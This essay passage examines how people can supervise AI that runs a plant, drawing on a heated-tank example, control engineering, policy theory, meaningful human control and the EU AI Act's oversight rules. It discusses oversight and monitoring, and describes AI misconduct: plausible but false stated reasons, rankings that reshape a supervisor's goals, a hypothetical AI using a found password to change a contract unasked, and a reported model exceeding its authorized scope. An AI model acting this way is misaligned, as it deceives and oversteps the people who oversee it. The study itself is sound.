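The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give people a similar role in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying tasks for them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be of this kind.

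Narayanan and Kapoor reject both leaving safety decisions entirely to the AI while it runs and requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that a person who had to approve every action would end up doing so without checking, or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods between these extremes, such as audits, monitoring that alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and limits on what the system can access. For work that needs superhuman speed, such as nuclear reactor control, they point out that engineers build narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole system.

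The essay gives people much more to do than set a purpose. It says that anyone who has outsourced software knows that saying unambiguously what is wanted is "a surprisingly big part of the overall effort". It places human work at the boundaries between AI systems that perform different tasks, and warns that letting AI do larger tasks "end-to-end" makes it harder to understand and control. A person who sets only the top-level purpose has no role at any of those boundaries. The essay therefore favors a supervisor who specifies many intermediate tasks over one who specifies only the purpose.

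The view of AI as normal technology also relies mostly on argument and historical comparison, such as the shift from manual labour to monitoring machines in factories. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and say that controlling AI without first aligning its aims with ours "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to regard AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. This dispute is about whether an AI would stay within the limits people set, but the heated tank example raises a difficulty that would remain even if the AI obeyed perfectly.

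### A heater with too little power

Suppose the outlet pipe is still leaking 0.5 kilograms a second, and the crew can't close the leak until a part arrives. Then part of the heater fails, and the rest can supply only 440 kilowatts.

Holding the level steady at full delivery would still take an inflow of 5.5 kilograms a second and 460 kilowatts. With 440, the temperature rises by only

440 ÷ (5.5 × 4.18) = 19.1 degrees,

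so the customer gets the full flow at 39.1 °C. Alternatively, the plant can heat less water. At 40 °C, the heater can manage

440 ÷ (4.18 × 20) = 5.26 kilograms a second,

of which 0.5 leaks away and 4.76 reaches the customer.

As a third option, the plant can temporarily deliver the full 5 kilograms at 40 °C by letting the tank lose 0.24 kilograms a second. At that rate, the tank's 900 kilograms would last about 63 minutes, though the plant would have to stop earlier to keep the heater under water.

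| Choice | Water in | Water delivered | Temperature | Stored water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flow | 5.5 kg/s | 5 kg/s | 39.1 °C | Steady |
| Keep the temperature | 5.26 kg/s | 4.76 kg/s | 40 °C | Steady |
| Use the reserve | 5.26 kg/s | 5 kg/s | 40 °C | Falls by 0.24 kg/s |

The purpose "five kilograms a second at 40 °C" does not determine which of these to prefer. The first two both miss the target, one by about 4 per cent of the temperature rise and the other by about 5 per cent of the flow. A customer filling a swimming pool will hardly notice the cooler water, but it is useless to one melting a wax that stays solid below 39.5 °C. Whoever chooses completes the purpose by adding something to it, such as "flow matters more than temperature".

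One purpose may also take priority without anyone choosing it. If an operator raises the inflow to 5.5 to save the level, the temperature controller runs out of heating power while the delivery controller can still open its valve. The water cools to 39.1 °C and the flow stays the same. Flow takes priority over temperature only because the heater reached its limit before the valve did.

Rasmussen and Goodstein call the operators' supervisory task "in many respects a completion of the system design" for the situation at hand. If an AI runs the plant, it takes over this work of completing the design as well as control of the pumps and valves.

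### Ends that take shape among the means

The political scientist Charles Lindblom found the same difficulty in government. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), he imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each he would trade for the others. He would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls, and pick the one that achieved the most. Or he could aim to keep prices level, allow for a few other goals that complicate this, and not try to rank them beforehand.

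Lindblom distinguished the root method from the branch method. In the root method, according to *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah course notes, people usually clarify objectives before they analyse policies. In the branch method, the two are "closely intertwined". The proposal that people set the purpose and AI chooses the means divides the two stages of the root method between them.

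Lindblom argues that an administrator using the branch method chooses among values and among instruments at the same time when he selects a policy. Suppose one policy would bring 2 per cent inflation and 6 per cent unemployment, and another 3 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment. An administrator who picks the second accepts an extra percentage point of inflation to avoid a point of unemployment. He may not have known he would accept this trade-off until he saw the two policies, and he might refuse it if inflation were already at 10 per cent.

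Lindblom argued against the root method partly because it required an enormous amount of calculation, and AI weakens that objection. But the method also requires a huge inquiry into what the members of a society value, and more computing power can't supply answers that people have not yet formed.

The philosopher Henry Richardson thinks it can be rational to work out one's values as one goes along, though one might object that an administrator who does this is just making them up. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) describes a relation called specification, in which one end makes another more definite. He distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from finding a means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends we start with need not apply without exception to every possible act.

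For example, the tank's owner might begin with "deliver water at 40 °C" and arrive at "deliver water at 40 °C, but let it cool by up to a degree before cutting the supply". The second isn't a means to the first, and nobody could have deduced it from the first. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, recommends choosing the version that fits best with all of one's other ends, so that the choice isn't arbitrary. It adds that a trained perception of the situation helps one recognise those ends. The owner may care about the customer's business, the fuel bill and the life of the heater, and realise only when the heater fails that he can't satisfy all three. If he never hears about the failure, he has no occasion to work out what he wants.

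Rasmussen described engineering design in much the same way. He and Goodstein write that designing with new technology requires "a continuous iteration between considerations of purposes, functions and equipment". A designer might be asked for water at 45 °C, discover that the heater would cost twice as much, and ask the customer whether 40 °C would do. If the customer agrees, the purpose changes because of what the designer learned about heaters.

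Rasmussen and Goodstein add that designing with proven technology mostly means updating earlier designs. Many of the conflicts have already appeared in earlier plants, so an owner can state the purpose fairly completely before anyone chooses the equipment. Setting the purpose and leaving the rest to an AI should therefore work best for ordinary plants in ordinary conditions.

### How far the argument reaches

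The owner still doesn't have to approve every choice of means. If two identical pumps are available, he has no reason to care which one the AI starts. A choice affects the purpose only when the options differ in something he cares about, and in a well-run plant most choices probably don't affect it.

The owner could also tell the AI how to trade one shortfall against another. Suppose he sets the cost of water below the target temperature at $100 an hour for each degree, and the cost of flow below the target at $500 an hour for each kilogram a second. Keeping the flow would then cost about $86 an hour and keeping the temperature about $118, so the AI should keep the flow. This works until the customer switches to the wax, when losing the last half-degree costs far more than $50 an hour. The owner has to foresee conflicts between his goals, just as designers once had to foresee faults. Neither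 can foresee them all, so his list of priorities will be incomplete.

A good AI could sometimes complete the purpose as its owner would have done. If the owner has always refused to sell lukewarm water, the AI can learn this from his records. But if he has never considered the question, he may have no preference to discover, and then the AI's choice settles what the purpose is, however loyal the AI may be. *Difficulties in making powerful aligned AI* makes a similar point about instructions such as "Please be helpful and harmless to your human operators". The writer of such an instruction assumes that he means something coherent, and leaves open how the machine should understand it.

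A more capable AI may run into this more often. Writing about reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a numerical reward, DeepMind (2020) warned that when a task is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that is quite different from the intended one and that a poorer algorithm would miss. A language model that reads a purpose in words may be better at guessing the intention. Still, an AI that can find 50 ways to run the tank will come across more differences the owner has never thought about than an AI that can find only 3.

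A person can hold the purpose while an AI chooses the means, as long as the available means don't differ in ways that matter to that person. When they do differ in those ways, the AI decides part of the purpose unless some arrangement returns that decision to a person. There are at least three such arrangements.

### Recording the reasons

The AI could record a reason with each decision, so that the owner can see how it carried out his purpose. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a way to organise such records for software in *Intent specifications* (2000). *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) explains that her method is based on the abstraction hierarchy. Ordinary specifications describe what a system does and how. Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson explain that an intent specification also records why, using seven levels that each support a different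 kind of reasoning. Links between neighbouring levels let an engineer trace a requirement down to the code, or a piece of code back up to the reason for it.

For the tank, an entry might read, "Kept the flow at 5 kilograms a second and let the water cool to 39.1 °C, assuming the customer can use water at that temperature." The owner might know that the assumption is false. Without the entry, he would see only a slightly low temperature and might attribute it to the weather.

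Links also help when the purpose changes. In *Semantic Decoupling*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist used traceability matrices, which are tables linking requirements to parts of the design, to estimate how sensitive a design is to changes in its requirements. They demonstrated the method on the control software for a NASA service robot. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it shows that engineers can use the method on real software, but not that they make fewer mistakes with it.

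The main drawback is the work of writing the reasons down. Hillman (2024), in a presentation to systems engineers, says that previous attempts to capture design intent or design rationale "have not been successful". Part of the difficulty, according to Rasmussen and Goodstein, is that the staff of systems of moderate size and risk may not miss the designer's reasons, because they can often see for themselves what each function is for. People most need the designer's reasons to handle rare events in large plants, and someone has to record them years before anyone uses them.

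An AI can write a reason as it makes each decision, which removes much of this effort. But the owner still has to read the reasons, and if the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and each entry takes half a minute, that takes more than eight hours. The reasons might also be wrong, since an AI can give a plausible reason for a choice it made on other grounds. And because the owner reads the entry after the water has cooled, he can use it to correct the next decision but not the one it records.

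### Explanations organised by level

An explanation given during the event could let a person step in earlier. However, many explanations of AI decisions give only the immediate trigger, such as "I opened the valve because the flow was below 5 kilograms a second". That statement is accurate but leaves out what the owner needs to know.

An explanation organised by the abstraction hierarchy would start with the purpose: the customer is getting enough water, but it is 0.9 degrees too cool. At the level of abstract function, 440 kilowatts are heating 5.5 kilograms of water a second, and 0.5 of those leak out before reaching the customer. At lower levels, the owner could learn that part of the heater has failed and that a weld is waiting for repair. He could then see that the temperature depends partly on the leak, and ask whether a temporary clamp would help. Rasmussen and Goodstein made a similar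 proposal in 1987, to add "explain" and "query" to Sheridan's list of supervisory functions. They thought it critical that the computer be able to justify its conclusions.

Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns have proposed using the hierarchy to organise explanations of AI. In a later experiment on simulated lending, they had non-experts choose investments with an AI assistant's help, and gave some of them background knowledge that experts considered important. Those given this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but their overall investment results did not improve. The experiment tested background knowledge rather than a full set of levels, so it supports the proposal only indirectly. It does suggest that people who know more about the field are better at recognising bad advice, which is useful to a supervisor who must notice when an AI has completed a purpose wrongly.

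Explanations take time and attention too. In Rasmussen and Goodstein's interactive system, the computer saves operators from having to combine readings, but they have to find the right display or ask the right question instead. An owner who has never thought about the reserve in the tank won't ask how long it will last. The designer also has to build the hierarchy and keep it up to date. The earlier display experiments showed that information about functions mainly helps people who already understand the plant. To get a better view of the choice through this remedy, the person therefore has to learn about the means, which the original proposal was supposed to spare him.

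### Referring conflicts to people

The AI could also stop and ask whenever two priorities conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor mention research on systems that learn when to pass a decision to a human operator, based on uncertainty or risk. Of the three remedies, only this one gives the choice back to a person before it takes effect.

The AI first has to notice the conflict. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists the ability to ask the user as an advantage of AI systems built for limited tasks, but only if the system recognizes that a situation is ambiguous. The tank's two controllers would never ask, because each responds only to its own target. Uncertainty isn't always a good trigger for asking, either. An AI might be quite certain that the plant can deliver either 5 kilograms a second at 39.1 °C or 4.76 at 40 °C, and so have no question about the physics, even though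 the owner has never said which he prefers. The AI should ask when the options differ in a way that the stated purpose doesn't settle.

The person also depends on the AI to list the options. If the AI offers only the two steady choices, the owner may never learn that he could use the reserve. Rasmussen and Goodstein expected operators to consider the available resources as well as company policy when choosing priorities, so even someone who chooses only the priorities needs to know something about the equipment.

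If the AI asked too many questions, the owner would end up rubber-stamping again. At 200 referrals a day and three minutes each, he would need ten hours to answer them properly. He could ask the AI to learn from his answers and refer fewer cases, but an answer may not reveal a general priority. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* describes Lindblom's view that people can often agree on means while disagreeing about purposes. The owner and the customer might both want to cut the flow tonight, the owner to save fuel and the customer to keep his wax melted. If the AI recorded the owner's choice as "temperature matters more than flow", it would be wrong about him and might waste his fuel the next time.

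Finally, the plant keeps running while the person decides. In the heated tank, the AI can keep both options open by drawing on the reserve. If the owner takes 20 minutes to answer, the tank loses about 280 kilograms of water, nearly a third of what it holds, without the customer noticing. Designers could build in such reserves to give people time to choose. When a disturbance can do damage within seconds, no affordable reserve is large enough, so people have to settle the priority beforehand, as engineers did when they set the limit for the reactor's safety trip.

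## Authority and accountability as the human role

When an AI refers a choice to a plant's owner, the owner's answer settles the matter, even if the AI would have chosen better. This suggests another account of the human role, in which people keep the right to decide what a plant is for and the duty to answer for that decision, whether or not a machine reasons about it better. That right and duty are the last two of the four senses of occupying a level, and the account needs only those two.

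The claim that people are entitled to decide doesn't rest on their having better judgement, so a new model with a higher score can't refute it. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends, and her right to refuse doesn't depend on knowing more medicine than they do. But an entitlement comes from a law or an owner and can be withdrawn, and a person may hold it formally without being able to use it.

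### Control without a hand on the controls

A detailed version of this position came out of a debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and several governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an account that also covers cars and other machines.

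The two philosophers argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to change what matters. Someone with more influence may still misjudge what the system can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act, so a court may be unable to convict either person, even if politicians want somebody to be held responsible.

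Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if either had been different. One of their examples is a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

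The temperature controller in the heated tank has a similar weakness, because it tracks a temperature rather than the owner's reason for wanting it. But the condition applies to the whole system, including its people. If an operator resets the target when the customer's needs change, the operator and controller together track the reason.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. He needn't be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits somebody, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

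Neither condition requires anyone to reason better than the machine, and the relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator instead of the operator. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control and is guilty of the attack.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues for a stricter reading, in which the system has to track normative reasons, the ones that really count for or against an act. On that reading, a plant run exactly as a reckless owner wished might not be under meaningful human control. However, people who dispute a plant's purpose would then also dispute whether anyone controls it.

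### From steering to values

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, ask which reasons a system should track, and whose. They start from the traffic psychologist John Michon's three tasks of a driver: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and working the wheel and pedals. On this model, someone who only tells a car where to go could count as controlling it. They consider this standard too weak, because such a person holds "very loose reins" on processes he may not understand. An owner who sets a purpose and leaves all the means to an AI is in much the same position.

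Their alternative is a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Immediate intentions, such as to brake, are the closest. Plans, such as to drive home, are further away, and norms and values, such as the rules of the road, are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and affect behaviour through nearer ones. Because only relative distance counts, somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater is acting on an immediate intention, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

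Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in its "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to its driver's immediate intentions, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. He also intended to arrive safely, but the car could not act on that more distant reason, because it didn't detect the lorry and could neither recognise that he was unable to intervene nor pull over by itself. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the machine respond to more of the reasons that matter.

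They suggest, as an example design policy, that a system should follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their story, a tired driver called John passes a wrecked car and wants to carry on home. His car pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the legal duty to help is more distant than his plan. They don't insist on this policy, and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, examines how to put such ideas into practice.

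Moving up the scale answers the question "why", as it does in the abstraction hierarchy, although the two schemes order different things. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to be home early so that she can work well the next day.

| | Scale of reasons | Abstraction hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| What it orders | People's reasons for what a system does | Descriptions of one system |
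| One end | An intention to brake or steer now | The material and position of the parts |
| Other end | The norms and values of a society | What the system is for |
| Who belongs where | Drivers typically at the near end, governments at the far end | Nobody in particular |

Conservation of energy does not belong on the scale because it holds whether or not anyone intends it. A supervisor who knew everyone's reasons for every action would still not know whether a damaged heater can warm the full flow of water. The abstraction hierarchy includes such physical facts, but it has no rule for deciding whose purpose should prevail.

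The example policy includes such a rule, but only for reasons at different distances. In the heated tank, flow and temperature belong to the same purpose, so the policy gives no way to choose between them.

### Purposes from above

The top of the abstraction hierarchy consists largely of reasons that the operator did not choose. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces how these reasons reach the operator. He draws the control of a hazardous process as a stack of levels: government at the top, then regulators and associations, the company, its management, the staff, and the work itself. These are levels of organization, whereas the levels of the abstraction hierarchy are different ways of describing the same system.

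At the top, a government weighs safety against employment and the balance of trade. Regulators and industry associations turn its laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and a company interprets the rules for its own equipment. Each step adds local detail, and Rasmussen observes that the choices also multiply, because there are several ways to carry out any objective.

Some laws deliberately leave much of this work to the lower levels. In the United States, a "general duty clause" requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The clause lets each company work out how to comply, because regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed rules, which was too slow for new technology.

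Parliament might decide to reduce pollution, and a regulator might turn that into a limit for each power station chimney. The company might choose to meet the limit by cutting output instead of fitting a filter. The shift supervisor then decides which boiler to turn down. Rasmussen and Goodstein call the operator the designer's "representative on site", and a representative may have wide discretion while still acting for somebody else.

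If people keep the right to decide the purpose, the human supervisor with most of that right is an institution. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for this because they hold that a company or a state can be in control of a system. An institution can also do things that an operator at a screen cannot, such as buy a larger heater or withdraw the AI.

Tracing, however, needs an individual who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an institution can lack such a person even if nobody in it means harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do.

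Institutions with the authority to supervise can also become worse at it over time. Rasmussen argues that pressure to save money and effort moves ordinary practice towards the boundary of safe operation. In his analysis of shipping, a depressed market in the 1980s weakened the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners, and the owners influenced the societies that certified their ships.

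His remedy is to ask whether every decision-maker, from the minister to the driver, has usable objectives, information about the actual state of affairs, the competence to act, and a commitment to safety. He proposes describing each person's work as a means-ends hierarchy to show the constraints and the available choices. A regulator or a manager might therefore need such a description as much as an operator does.

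### A signature without understanding

A person with authority but no understanding may be able to do little more than sign off on decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people do it poorly. These policies can make a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt.

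Lack of time is part of the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

More senior people make fewer decisions, but each one may demand more knowledge, and a formal duty to consider everything relevant doesn't give them the ability to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, on what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon. She has to know its range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, and whether it will need closer supervision. She must also ask whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

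The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to make oversight more than a formality. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
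- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so these duties could apply in a power station's control room.

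As of October 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, including infrastructure, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer a veto but no choice over the system's purpose, which the provider specifies. Even when a system is designed so that people can notice they are relying on it too much, they may not notice.

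Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. This answers the objection better than requiring another person to sign off, because it requires understanding when people have time to acquire it. It also fits the tracing condition, which requires understanding the system's abilities and effects but not its every step. The tank's owner, for example, doesn't need to know about welds, but he should know whether his AI can find out what the customer uses the water for.

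Approval in advance can't cover everything, though. The board that accepted a system won't be in the control room when something happens that it never considered, so somebody on shift has to understand enough to recognise that the board's approval doesn't extend to that case.

### Advice that shapes the purpose

Authority may also be hollow if the machine has influenced what its supervisor wants. Suppose a power station's AI offers the manager three operating plans every morning, ranked by cost. He can choose any of them, but after a year he has come to think of the station mainly as something to run cheaply, and he sets the next year's goals accordingly. The AI then acts in line with his reasons, although its rankings helped to produce them. The system would still pass a test of tracking, because its behaviour matches the manager's reasons.

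Green's review supports part of this objection, since he reports that algorithms can change how decision-makers weigh different considerations. For example, a judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending might think more about risk and less about how detention would affect the defendant's family. Lou and colleagues add that AI agents infer the preferences of the people they work with and predict their responses. They argue, without trial data, that a person and an agent can share an understanding of the situation even though the person no longer really oversees the agent.

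Human advisers influence purposes too, and we don't usually say that a minister has lost her authority because her officials persuaded her. If purposes take shape while people compare means, good advice should sometimes change them. But according to the theory of responsibility behind Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a decision that results from manipulation or strong nudging is not the person's own, even if it responds to reasons. So the manager should ask whether he would stand by his new goals if he knew how the AI had selected its plans and what it had left out.

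He can partly test this by writing down his priorities before he sees the plans, or by asking for the same plans in a different order. If the order changes his choice, he was following the ranking more than his own priorities. He will find it harder to notice an option that the AI never mentions, so he needs other people who care about the station for different reasons, such as the engineers, the neighbours and the regulator. They are a weaker check if they all take advice from the same AI.

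### Blame for someone who could not have acted

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Rasmussen writes that people hardly ever follow work rules to the letter, because the rules can't allow for every local circumstance. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by following normal practice. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

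Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people handled the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew's work, and each tried to be cost-effective in their own area. Working separately, they could hardly have seen how their decisions would combine. He argues that once many people's decisions have created the conditions for an accident in this way, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can set it off. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

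According to Green, policies on human oversight can also shift accountability towards frontline operators. Tesla's defence after the 2016 crash did the same by saying that the driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that he may have lacked suitable training or not known his own limits in this new kind of car, and that the name "autopilot" may have misled him.

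These cases count against making the person at the screen answer for everything the system does, but they are compatible with giving a duty to whoever has the power to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, he normally defers to it. Since he has no time to make the judgement himself, he can't reasonably answer for it, but he is still responsible for having checked beforehand, as far as possible, that the system would let him do his duty. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check, and they are responsible if they fail to do their part. The designers have a duty to make such checks practicable.

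Likewise, if a fault in a plant does damage faster than the supervisor can understand it, the company shouldn't hold the supervisor accountable for the outcome. Before the plant starts, the company can work out who has the information, time and power to affect each kind of decision. For some decisions, nobody on shift will have all three, and the designer or the board should answer for those.

Responsibility may then spread so widely that everyone can point to somebody else. Rasmussen and a colleague developed accident maps that could help an inquiry. One map, for a lorry that spilled oil into a drinking water supply, shows contributing decisions ranging from national transport policy and road maintenance to the driver's choice of speed. A map like this discourages an inquiry from looking no further than the driver, but the inquiry still has to decide how much blame each person on the map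 deserves.

### Knowing what someone wants and having permission

As AI systems get better at working out what people want, it becomes more important to separate inferring a purpose from having authority to pursue it. Even a correct inference doesn't give an AI authority, which has to come from somebody entitled to grant it. Suppose the AI that runs the heated tank correctly infers that the owner would like cheaper electricity, and finds a password that would let it change his contract with the supplier. He might be delighted with the new price, but he never authorised the AI to sign contracts.

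A recent decision by OpenAI depended partly on this difference. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). That finding alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood its limits or understood and exceeded them. Better reasoning about purposes might correct a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model from exceeding limits it understood. It might make this more likely, because a model confident about what its user really wants has an apparent reason to ignore the limits. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, a company's limit on what a model may act on is more distant than the immediate task, so under their example policy the limit should have taken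 priority.

In this case, OpenAI used its authority as an institution by withholding a product, without anyone having to overrule the model one action at a time. It needed tests that showed where the model went and the power to refuse the release, but it did not need to be better than the model at the tasks in those tests. However, OpenAI was judging its own product in the kind of competitive market that Rasmussen thought would weaken such judgements.
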